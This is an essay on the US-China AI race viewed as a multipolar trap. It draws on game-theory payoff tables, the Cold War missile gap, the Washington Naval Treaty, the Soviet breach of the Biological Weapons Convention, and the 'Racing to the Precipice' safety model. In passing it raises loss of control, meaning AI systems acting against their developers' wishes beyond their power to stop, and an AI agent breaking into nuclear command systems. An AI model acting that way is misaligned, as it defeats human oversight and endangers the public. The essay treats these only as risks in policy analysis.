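# The multipolar trap and the AI race between nations

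## What a multipolar trap is and how it bears on the case for national AI leadership

The case for national leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) is that a country has to build the most capable systems before its rivals do, because whoever comes second loses. US President Donald Trump made this argument on 13 September 2026, when a reporter in Ireland asked him whether the AI industry should slow down or be regulated. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026), he answered that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". A day earlier, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Trump blamed such warnings on "negative forces" and thought that winning would itself help with the risks.

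Many critics of the AI race reply that the two countries are in a multipolar trap, where each party's best move, given the others' moves, leads to an outcome that all of them like less than one they could reach together. This does not make Trump's reasoning wrong, because each country is correct that it would lose by stopping alone. But when both race, they end up with an outcome neither wanted. Somebody should therefore change the incentives that keep them racing, which is different from advising a country to stop or to spend more.

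### Alexander's fish farms and the older ideas behind them

The American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularized the term "multipolar trap" in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Moloch is the ancient god of child sacrifice who appears in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, and Alexander used him as a symbol for any system that persists even though everyone inside it hates it.

In Alexander's example, a thousand identical fish farms share a lake, and each earns $1,000 a month before pollution. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so the waste from all thousand wipes out the profit. A filter stops one farm's pollution and costs $300 a month to run. If every farmer runs a filter, each earns $700. Then one farmer, Steve, switches his off. He now earns $999 and everyone else earns $699. Others copy him. Once four hundred farmers have stopped filtering, Steve earns $600, less than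 he did when everyone filtered, and the farmers who still run filters earn $300.

These farmers can all act sensibly and still end up worse off. A filter costs its owner $300 and saves him only the $1 of damage that his own waste does to his own farm, so he is $299 better off without it, whatever the others do. Once more than three hundred farmers have stopped filtering, every farm on the lake earns less than the $700 it would have made if everyone filtered. A voluntary pact has the same problem, because each farmer wants the others to join it while he stays out.

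Alexander saw one pattern in this and in a dozen or so other cases. People competing over one thing get a chance to give up something else for an advantage. Those who take it prosper and the rest drop out. In the end, everyone has about the same relative standing as before but has lost what they gave up. The Alignment Forum's *Moloch*, a wiki entry on a website for AI safety research, describes the result as a bad Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Alexander's list also includes arms races. According to the passage as copied into a reader's notes, *Moloch*, large countries spend 5% to 30% of their budgets on defence. In peacetime this takes money from health, schools and growth, but a country that spends too little risks invasion by a neighbour that spent more.

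The mathematics was already known. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, in 1950. In it, each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both keep silent than if they both betray. In 1968 the biologist Garrett Hardin wrote about the tragedy of the commons, in which each herder gains by putting one more animal on a shared pasture, so they keep adding animals until the pasture is bare. Alexander's lake example has the same structure as Hardin's pasture, but adds prices.

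Among states, the closest precursor to the multipolar trap is the security dilemma, which the political scientist John Herz named in 1950. With no government above them, states arm to be safe, but this frightens others into arming too, and nobody ends up safer. This can happen even if no state wants anything that belongs to another. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when a state cannot tell its neighbour's defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI seem hard to tell apart, because a model that finds software flaws for people who want to repair them can find the same flaws for an attacker. China has voiced concern that the cyber capabilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model, could be used as a weapon against its interests, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

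Alexander mostly broadened the idea. He argued that in a crowded competition, a party that shows restraint is driven out and a less scrupulous one takes its place, so the participants' decency hardly matters. He also denied that government is a general way out, since governments pull their citizens out of some traps and fall into others themselves. And he argued that the things that keep traps mild weaken as technology advances. Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*, a set of extracts, lists the four he meant: spare resources, physical limits, the need of firms and politicians to please people, and coordination.

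The essay contains a version of the leadership argument. Alexander wrote that a society could wall itself off and refuse to research strong AI, but those outside would not refuse, and the society would still fall. His solution was a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all fields, which would share human values and be strong enough to end the competition permanently. This is close to Trump's idea that winning takes care of the risks. Alexander's solution leaves open whose superintelligence this would be when two governments each want one.

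### One table and three games

One of Alexander's examples differs from the fish farms. He imagines a country with two rules. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must help kill anybody who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. The citizens all hate this but comply. They would gladly stop if the others stopped, whereas Steve switches off his filter even when all the other fish farmers keep theirs running. This difference determines which kinds of remedy could work, and a small table makes it precise.

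In this example, two countries, A and B, can each race to build the most capable AI or hold back. The numbers are invented and show how much each country likes each outcome, with A's number first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B holds back, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If B races, A gets 3 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing in either case, and so does B, so both race and get 3 each, when they would get 6 each if both held back. Promising to hold back does not help, because each would break its promise even if it fully believed the other's.

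A penalty for cheating does help. Suppose both countries sign an agreement, and a country that races afterwards loses *f* points. If *f* is above 2, a country that expects its partner to hold back no longer gains by racing, because 8 − *f* is less than 6. If it expects its partner to race, it will still race unless *f* is above 3, which makes 3 − *f* less than 0.

Repetition can take the place of a penalty. Let the countries play round after round, and let each answer a single betrayal by racing for ever after. If *d* is the weight a country gives to the next round compared with the present one, holding back pays as long as

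6/(1 − *d*) ≥ 8 + 3*d*/(1 − *d*),

which comes to *d* ≥ 0.4. The next round has to matter at least 40% as much as this one. That assumes the victim notices the cheating after one round. If noticing takes two rounds, the cheater collects 8 twice and the threshold goes up to about 63%.

The game changes if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 8, perhaps because a system that a country builds in a hurry is dangerous to that country as well. A now prefers to hold back if B does (6 against 5), but still prefers to race if B races (3 against 0). This is a coordination game, also called a stag hunt. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and although restraint is better for both sides, which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 6*p* to A and racing is worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), so A has to be at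 least 75% sure that B will hold back. Restraint therefore requires grounds for confidence, but no punishment. Inspections could supply some of that confidence. They could also warn A early if B broke its word, so that A got 2 points instead of 0, which would lower the threshold to 50%. The country of electric shocks is a game of this kind played by a whole population.

If the value of mutual racing for A in the original table rises from 3 to 7, perhaps because A expects to win or wants the technology soon for its own sake, the game becomes a deadlock. A now prefers mutual racing (7) to mutual restraint (6), so racing is no trap for A. If B has the same preference, there is nothing to repair. If B's values are unchanged, only B is worse off than under mutual restraint, and reassuring A is useless because A was never acting out of fear. B could try to compensate A for restraint, since B would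 gain 3 points and A would lose only 1, though the bargain would still need enforcing. B could also try to persuade A that the race is worse than A thinks.

A trap in the strict sense therefore meets two conditions: each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. In a coordination game, neither side gains by racing if the other holds back. In a deadlock, at least one side would reject mutual restraint even if it were guaranteed. All three look like two countries racing from the outside, and real payoffs are hard to observe, though researchers at RAND have tried to model them for AI.

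### What mutual racing is supposed to cost

The 3 in the corner of the table matters a great deal. People who call the AI race a trap give three reasons for thinking that mutual racing is worse than mutual restraint.

Weaker safety most closely resembles the fish farm example. Testing a system before release takes time and staff, just as a filter costs $300, and most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster goes to other people. A developer under pressure from a rival therefore has a reason to test less.

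Rivals' spending can also cancel out. Coe and Dalton (2023) describe arming as a costly diversion of labour and capital from the economy to the military. If two countries both double their spending and the gap between them stays the same, neither is more secure. This applies only partly to AI. Unlike a missile, a data centre has paying customers in peacetime, so much AI spending would make sense even without a rival. That raises the value of mutual racing and moves the game somewhat closer to deadlock.

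The last is a higher risk of war. The Straits Times reports that some security specialists want Washington and Beijing to prepare for an AI agent that gets into a nuclear command system, or for an AI-triggered cyberattack that the target mistakes for a deliberate one. Theorists have long disagreed about whether build-ups cause wars. Deterrence theorists in the line of Thomas Schelling hold that strength prevents attack by making the likely losses too great, while Jervis and others hold that a build-up can set off the spiral it was meant to prevent. Both can be right about different weapons, so the general debate does not settle whether an AI build-up makes war more likely.

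### The five premises of the leadership argument

The slogan "Whoever wins AI wins" justifies a policy only if five unstated claims are true.

1. The rival will race whatever we do. The Straits Times judges that neither government trusts the other's motives and that neither wants to slow down. That fits the claim, but it fits a coordination game just as well, in which each side races only because it expects the other to.

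2. Coming first brings a large and lasting advantage. The strong version is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. In estimates that the fact-checking site PolitiFact gathered in January 2026, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought a Chinese company would match the best new US model in roughly six to 18 months, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, put Chinese models six months behind. A lead of that length is decisive only if its holder can do something irreversible within it.

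3. More spending makes coming first likelier. White House's *Lead the World in SI* takes this for granted when it presents federal support for new technology as a way to outpace competitors. ("SI" is for super intelligence, which the page uses for AI in general.) One complication is distillation, the training of a smaller model to copy a larger one's behaviour. US officials accuse several Chinese companies of doing this to American models on an industrial scale, and Beijing calls the accusation unfounded. If the officials are right, part of what the leader spends also speeds up the follower.

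4. Losing is worse than the dangers of racing. In the table this is the claim that 3 is more than 0. Trump supports it by denying the dangers, as warnings about "things that won't happen". Someone who takes loss of control seriously, meaning AI systems that act against their developers' wishes in ways the developers cannot stop, may put the two numbers the other way round. A country that did so would hold back even against a rival that raced.

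5. No agreement can be checked. Coe and Dalton note that efforts to limit arming comprehensively have been rare: the major powers made them between the world wars, and the superpowers at the start of the Cold War. For AI the two governments would first have to agree on what an unsafe system looks like. How much checking they would need depends on the game, since a prisoner's dilemma calls for enough to punish cheating, and a coordination game only for enough to keep confidence up.

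A person can believe all five of these and still not be in a trap, because none of them is about whether mutual restraint would be better than mutual racing. Trump's remarks suggest that he thinks mutual restraint would be worse. In a post of 14 September, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Trump claims 'sick conspiracy' on AI benefits China, touts US regulatory power*, he wrote that people were arguing about AI only because the United States was "leading, by a lot", and added "Don't kill the Golden Goose". Taken at face value, that is a deadlock preference, which no inspection scheme would address. But public remarks are poor evidence of what a government would accept in private, and one person's ranking of the outcomes does not establish a country's.

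### Whether people can build their way out

In a reply to Alexander on the site Nintil, the blogger Artir argues that the essay portrays people as more selfish and more helpless than they are. If people are 95% selfish instead of 100%, Artir suggests, most of the traps disappear. In the country of electric shocks, a family at dinner would admit to each other that they hate the rules, and they would not kill one another for saying so. They would tell their friends, and the system would fall as word spread. Artir adds that one-off prisoner's dilemmas are rare, that most of life is repeated games in which cooperation benefits the players, and that even real prisoners have cooperated when experimenters put them in the dilemma.

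The dinner-table solution works on a coordination game because it raises everyone's confidence in everyone else. It would not help at the lake, where every farmer already knows that the others hate the pollution. For the lake, Artir proposes a contract that binds only if all thousand farmers sign it, so each chooses between $0 without the contract and $700 with it. Once they have all signed, a court keeps fining anyone who switches off a filter until he complies. Artir concedes that a stubborn farmer could demand payment for his signature, and leaves that problem to the court as well.

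Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, had better evidence than thought experiments. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she collected cases of people who had looked after shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals for long periods, often without the state managing them. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers had been fighting over the best spots. They agreed to list every site, draw lots for them each September and move along by one site a day, so that everybody got a turn at the good ones. Enforcement took little effort, because the fisher who had the best site on a given day went out to use it and would have found anyone fishing there out of turn. Ostrom's cases show that a shared resource and self-interested users are not enough to guarantee ruin.

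These solutions are hard to apply to states. Ostrom studied only resources that each lay within a single country and had between 50 and 15,000 users. Artir's contract needs a court, and no court can fine the United States or China into compliance. Artir calls Alexander's account of arms races only "somewhat true", citing shrinking nuclear stockpiles and a falling share of US output spent on defence as signs that the world was moving towards the peaceful outcome. But world military spending has risen considerably since then. Artir also makes an exception for superintelligence, as one of the few such problems that look hard to overcome.

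States without a court can still enforce a bargain on each other, as players in a repeated game do, by threatening to race again if the other side cheats. This requires that they notice cheating soon, as the Alanya fishers did, and that there be a next round in which to carry out the threat. "Whoever wins AI wins" implies that there will be no next round. If a single victory ends the contest, the threat to race again has no force, and goodwill cannot get the countries to the 40% in the calculation above. But if a lead lasts six to 18 months and then closes, many rounds remain, and the two governments can use the threat to bargain.

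## Three earlier arms competitions: missiles, battleships and biological weapons

Governments acted on premises like these long before AI, and historians can now check some of the results. Between 1957 and 1961 the United States armed against a Soviet missile force that hardly existed. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to stop building battleships against each other, and the agreement held for over a decade. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons and then built the largest biological weapons programme in the world. The missile episode is evidence against racing and the biological weapons episode is evidence against holding back, while the naval treaty offers some support for each position.

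### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. That autumn it put the world's first two artificial satellites into orbit. American intelligence agencies had to estimate how many ICBMs would follow, with very little evidence. In December 1957 they judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 ready for use sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. In a 1968 paper included in the Central Intelligence Agency's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), Howard Stoertz of the agency called this the greatest overestimate of the period.

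American politicians compared such forecasts with the smaller number of missiles the United States planned to build, and called the difference the missile gap. Neil McElroy, the secretary of defense, testified in 1959 that the Soviets could soon have three missiles for every American one. John Kennedy, then a senator, made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecast, but it was still far too high. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter that the agency declassified in 2011, compares the forecast with the number of launchers the Soviet Union actually had.

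| | Actual Soviet launchers | Agencies' joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Air Force's head of intelligence explained his higher numbers in a dissent printed in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960). He believed Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority" and would not settle for a force that merely deterred attack.

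After watching the Soviet Union repeatedly test its first ICBM, the SS-6, the forecasters reasonably but wrongly assumed that it would deploy the missile widely. The SS-6 was huge and could not hold its fuel for long, and around 1958 Soviet leaders seem to have decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller successor. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, nevertheless boasted in February 1959 that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and CIA analysts accepted this as fact.

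American U-2 spy planes had photographed no missile launch site outside the test range, but they had not covered the whole Soviet Union, so the analysts concluded that missiles could still exist elsewhere. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, worked out from American experience that building a force of 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them.

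In August 1960 the agencies disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in mid-1963. The Air Force, which ran the American ICBM programme, expected up to 700. The CIA's director expected 400, and the Army and Navy expected 200. Parkinson and Potter say that the estimate's 36 dissenting footnotes supported the short-term interests of the services that wrote them. Robert McNamara, who became Kennedy's secretary of defense in 1961, gave a more charitable explanation in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*. He said that nobody had been trying to mislead anyone and that the Air Force had misread thin evidence.

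Better evidence arrived within a year. In August 1960 an American satellite sent back its first usable photographs of the Soviet Union. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev mainly wanted people to believe in a huge programme. By that summer the photographs were good enough to identify launch sites. In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, Office of the Historian, 1961). The Air Force still estimated about 50.

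The United States had meanwhile been speeding up its own programmes. Kennedy ordered more Polaris missile submarines on 30 January 1961 and again on 28 March, according to *Promise and Power*, Shapley's (2013) biography of McNamara. The build-up continued even after the photographs came in. In the autumn of 1961, the *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* put Soviet strength at 25 to 50 launchers and described the Soviet build-up as deliberately paced. McNamara still recommended that the United States go from 122 ICBMs and Polaris missiles in 1961 to 1,887 in 1967. He rejected the 3,569 that the Air Force and Navy had wanted because the extra missiles would destroy few extra targets.

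At the time, McNamara thought it better to waste money on too many missiles than to risk losing the country by having too few. In a private conversation in December 1962, quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), he advised Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for nuclear forces "and double it and buy it". If both sides plan this way, each will respond to the other's safety margin with a larger one.

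Khrushchev first responded by shipping medium-range missiles to Cuba in 1962. He had plenty of them, but from Soviet soil they could reach Europe and not the United States. Historians commonly count his shortage of ICBMs among the reasons for the move. The Soviet Union then built ICBMs in large numbers, and American forecasts were now too low. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* projected 600 to 700 Soviet launchers in fiscal year 1968, compared with the intelligence agencies' earlier forecast of 514 to 582. By 1968 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and the Soviet Union had 858, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*.

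American officials and strategists disagreed about whether the American build-up caused the Soviet one. McNamara came to think it did, and argued in a 1967 speech that each side's preparations "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side". Harold Brown, a later secretary of defense, thought the Soviets added weapons whether or not the Americans did, according to Arms Control Wonk. The nuclear strategist Wohlstetter (1974) granted that each side's forces depend somewhat on the other's, but objected to theories that attributed the whole competition to exaggerated fears.

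The timing partly supports Brown and Wohlstetter. The Soviet Union had begun developing its second generation of ICBMs by about 1958, before Kennedy ordered any missiles, and in September 1961 American agencies believed that Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred launchers. Some Soviet build-up was therefore coming anyway, though the American one may have made it faster and larger.

The game is hard to classify for the same reason. Part of the American motive was fear of an attack, and satellites could reduce that fear. But McNamara also told Kennedy that his plan should leave the United States with "a substantial military superiority" even after a Soviet attack. A government that wants superiority has, to some extent, the preferences of a deadlock game, which would explain why the photographs slowed the build-up so little. McNamara did see the security dilemma. He rejected a force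 able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike, partly because the Soviets would probably find it intolerable and respond with an arms race.

The episode counts against two premises of the leadership argument. The Americans greatly overestimated how fast the Soviets were building, expecting them to have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 when they had four. The Americans also gained a large lead in ICBMs but had lost most of it by 1968.

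American and Chinese AI developers hide less than Khrushchev did, since outsiders can test many of their models. Satellites can photograph data centres as they photographed launch sites, but the pictures don't show what the computers inside are doing. A bigger difference is that the American government was the only customer for the missiles its contractors built, and it decided how many to buy. If it found out that it had overestimated Chinese AI, it could not cancel the build-up as it could have cancelled Polaris submarines, because American companies are also competing with each other for paying customers.

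### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were allies, but they had begun to compete in building capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. These were the most expensive weapons of the time, and by 1921 Japan was spending nearly a third of its national budget on its navy. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap or cancel 66 capital ships, many still under construction, totalling almost 1.9 million tons.

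Britain, France, Italy, Japan and the United States signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. It capped the total tonnage of capital ships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. The ratio for the three largest navies was 5:5:3. No single ship could exceed 35,000 tons. The signatories scrapped ships, some of them unfinished, and agreed not to build new ones for ten years, according to Navy General Board. Britain got an exception for two battleships.

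Japan had the most reason to refuse, because its share was only 60% of the American one and its admirals wanted 70%. The head of its delegation, the navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, accepted anyway. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that he recognised the limits would also force the Americans to shrink their fleet, making it less of a threat to Japan. Japanese moderates also feared that a race would damage the economy. In exchange, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's telegrams to its delegation, so Hughes knew that Japan would settle for 60%.

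These preferences look like a real trap. Katō preferred limits on both fleets to a race against a richer country, but he could not have stopped building while the Americans carried on. The United States could have outbuilt everyone, but Congress did not want to pay for it. All three governments preferred mutual restraint, and each had reason to fear being the only one to hold back.

The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them. A battleship took about three years to build, on an open slipway in one of a few well-known yards, and nobody could mistake it for anything else. In the repeated game of the previous section, a cheater gains 8 points in every round before the victim notices. A country that secretly began a battleship in 1925 would have gained nothing by the time its rivals noticed, because it would have had only an unfinished hull. Its rivals could then have started ships of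 their own.

Even so, the negotiators had to close loopholes. According to Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history blog, they had to agree on how to measure tonnage, since a ship weighs much more with fuel than without. They also had to define an aircraft carrier, and they limited carriers to ten eight-inch guns so that nobody could put a flight deck on a battleship and call it a carrier.

The treaty left a loophole for cruisers, which are smaller warships. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes. Every large navy soon began to build cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit. The three largest navies did not cap these smaller ships until they signed another treaty in London in 1930, which also extended their battleship holiday to the end of 1936.

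The original agreement still had value despite this shift, because a fleet of cruisers was cheaper and less powerful than the battleships the powers would otherwise have built. But a cap moves effort towards whatever it leaves out, and negotiators have to expect that. An AI agreement that capped only the size of training runs, for example, would give developers a reason to work harder on better algorithms, which take up no space and are much harder to count.

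Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 that it would leave the treaty, and its obligations ended two years later. EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties* links the decision to resentment over the unequal ratio and to the aftermath of Japan's 1931 occupation of Manchuria. Officers who had opposed the treaty from the start had gained influence, and they wanted a navy that could keep the United States out of Asia while Japan expanded there.

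Better verification would not have prevented Japan's withdrawal. Japan left openly, following the treaty's own procedure, because its leaders now preferred a race to the existing limits. This preference had turned the trap of 1921 into a deadlock. Japan's leaders may also have misjudged their interests, since the ratio had guaranteed Japan 60% of the American tonnage however much American shipyards could build. In 1940 Congress authorised an increase of about 70% in the US Navy, which Japan had no hope of matching.

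People who favour an AI agreement can point out that this one held for more than a decade between countries that distrusted each other. Sceptics can reply that it held only while no signatory wanted to conquer its neighbours, and that it constrained the United States and Britain when they could have been preparing for war. Both descriptions are fair. It is harder to say whether an unlimited race in the 1920s would have left the democracies better prepared or brought the Japanese hardliners to power sooner.

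Battleships were unusually easy to limit because they were hard to hide and had no civilian use. A country that gave them up lost only naval power. Private yards built many of them, but always for governments. Large data centres are the AI input most like battleships, because they are conspicuous, expensive and slow to build. But they also run hospital software and film recommendations, so capping them would do some economic harm, and governments would have to distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones.

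### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons posed that problem. In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American offensive programme without asking for anything in return. He and his advisers saw little military use in germs for a country that had nuclear weapons, and they did not want to show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass killing. His decision gave new momentum to talks on a worldwide ban, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*. In August 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts. The convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975.

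The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors to check compliance. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme just as it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines. The Federation's *Biopreparat* reports that the organisation had about forty research and production sites, and that roughly half the staff worked on cures and antidotes while the other half developed weapons.

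Estimates of the programme's size range from 25,000 to about 70,000 people. The higher figure comes from Ken Alibek, who had been Biopreparat's deputy director for science, as reported in Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. He put some 40,000 people in Biopreparat (about 9,000 of them scientists and engineers), roughly 15,000 in the Ministry of Defence, and 10,000 in the Ministry of Agriculture, working on weapons against crops and livestock. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biological Weapons* gives a figure of between 25,000 and 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes. The estimates may differ partly because they count different groups of people. Even the lower one would make the programme larger than any other country has had.

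Western governments had suspicions but could not prove them. In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory, Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and scientists argued about the cause for years. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, became the first major insider to defect (University of Maryland lecture slides, 2013). Alibek followed in 1992, the same year Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the programme had existed.

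Pasechnik's career shows how well civilian work can hide military work. In 1974 the Soviet defence ministry offered him his own laboratory, with an unlimited budget and 400 of the best scientists, supposedly to compete with Western basic research. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he understood its real purpose only once it was running. A foreign satellite could not have detected a purpose that the laboratory's own director had at first missed.

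The formula for repeated games gives a rough idea of how much this secrecy mattered. If the victim takes *n* rounds to notice the cheating, restraint is the better choice only when *dⁿ* is at least 0.4, where *d* is again the weight of the next round compared with the present one. Pasechnik defected 17 years after the signing. If a round is a year, each year had to matter at least 95% as much as the one before, compared with 40% if the cheating had come to light after one year, and few governments are that patient. The threat of retaliation was weaker still because the United States did not want to have biological weapons again.

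The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, because it had decided to hold back whatever the Soviet Union did. Soviet motives are less clear, because most of the people who later described the programme worked for Biopreparat, where even managers did not have clearance to know why the leadership had decided to build it. The leadership may simply have liked being the only side with the weapons. But Alibek and many of his colleagues believed that the Americans were also cheating, and Alibek changed his mind only after visiting former American weapons sites in December 1991. If the leadership shared that belief, inspections in both countries might have kept the Soviet Union inside the ban.

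Opponents of restraint argue that American inaction has not led to inaction by rivals and has sometimes encouraged them to arm further. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, published this argument with two nuclear examples. Russia did not match American restraint in nuclear testing, and supporters of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences had wrongly promised that the Soviets would stop adding ICBMs. The biological weapons case is better evidence for this view than either example, because the Soviet Union was breaking a binding promise on a massive scale.

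It's weaker evidence that the United States should have kept racing. The Soviet programme killed Soviet citizens at Sverdlovsk, but it did not win the Cold War or let Moscow dictate to Washington. Nuclear weapons already deterred a large biological attack, so an American germ arsenal would have added little. This will not reassure someone who believes that advanced AI could bring a decisive strategic advantage, since on that view no other weapon would deter a country that had cheated its way to the lead.

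In AI, as in biology, the same staff and equipment can do harmless or dangerous work, and an inspector walking through a building might not be able to tell which. But AI needs far more hardware. A few fermenters fit in a vaccine plant, while training the most capable models takes huge numbers of specialised chips and as much electricity as a city uses. Soviet scientists had to defect to tell anyone what they were doing, whereas American AI researchers regularly change employers and some publicly criticise their old ones. Researchers in China have less freedom to do this, so an agreement that relied on insiders to speak up would expose American cheating sooner than Chinese cheating.

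## "Racing to the precipice": a model of how competition lowers safety

Most weapons mainly threaten the other side, but the anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk killed citizens of the country that made it. Advanced AI could do the same on a larger scale if its developers lost control of it. A developer in a race therefore has to weigh the danger of finishing second against the danger of finishing first with something unsafe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a short mathematical model of this choice. Economists and political scientists have since changed the model's assumptions, and some of its results have held up better than others.

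### The rules of the race

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 1 scores −0.1, so it loses to a team with a capability of 0.5 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.

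Once a team wins the race, only its precautions affect what happens next. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hits every team equally. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity, or how much it minds the rival's victory. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

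Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb programme, once took a position close to zero enmity even though the rival was Nazi Germany. Some physicists feared that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) quotes Compton's memoir, which records that he thought it better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending mankind. Compton later said he would stop the project only if the risk was above about three in a million.

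### Two teams that know each other's strength

Suppose the stronger of two teams leads by Δ in capability and takes safety *s*. If the weaker team lets it win, the weaker team can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. To overtake, the weaker team has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. It would then be the winner, so it could expect almost *s* − Δ. It stays behind as long as

(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ,

which comes to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its place, so it chooses a safety of Δ/*e*, or full safety if its lead is at least as large as *e*.

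When enmity is 0.5, the lead is 0.1 and both teams start out fully safe, the follower expects a payoff of 0.5 from letting the leader win. It can overtake by cutting its safety to just under 0.9, which raises its expected payoff to nearly 0.9. The leader then cuts its own safety to get back in front, and the two keep undercutting each other until the leader is at 0.2 and the follower at 0.1. They stop there because the follower now expects 0.1 whether it overtakes or not. The chance of disaster is then 80%. With a lead of 0.4, the same process stops with the leader at 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20%.

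With the small lead, both teams end up far worse off than if they had stayed fully safe: the leader expects 0.2 instead of 1, and the follower 0.1 instead of 0.5. That makes it a multipolar trap, but not quite a prisoner's dilemma. The leader gains nothing by cutting corners against a fully safe follower, because it would win anyway. Only the follower is tempted. An agreement between the two would therefore mainly have to stop the follower from cheating. (A model from Leuven extends this one to a moratorium.)

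The model supports part of the case for national leadership, since a team with a long lead has time to be careful. The lead it needs depends on how long the precautions take. If full precautions took two years (an invented figure), a six-month lead would be a Δ of 0.25. The leader would then take half the precautions at an enmity of 0.5 and a quarter of them at an enmity of 1. An 18-month lead would allow full precautions at the lower enmity and three quarters of them at the higher. But the model fixes the teams' capabilities from the start, so it can't be used to predict whether more spending by a government would lengthen its lead or only prompt the rival to spend more too.

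### When teams know less

To compare what teams do with less information, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners. If µ is 1, a team that drops all precautions can make up for even the largest gap in capability. If µ is 5, it can make up only a fifth of that gap.

A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*(*n* − 1)), where *n* is the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Cutting a precaution makes the team slightly more likely to win, but it also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway. That added risk matters more to a strong team, so more capable teams take more precautions.

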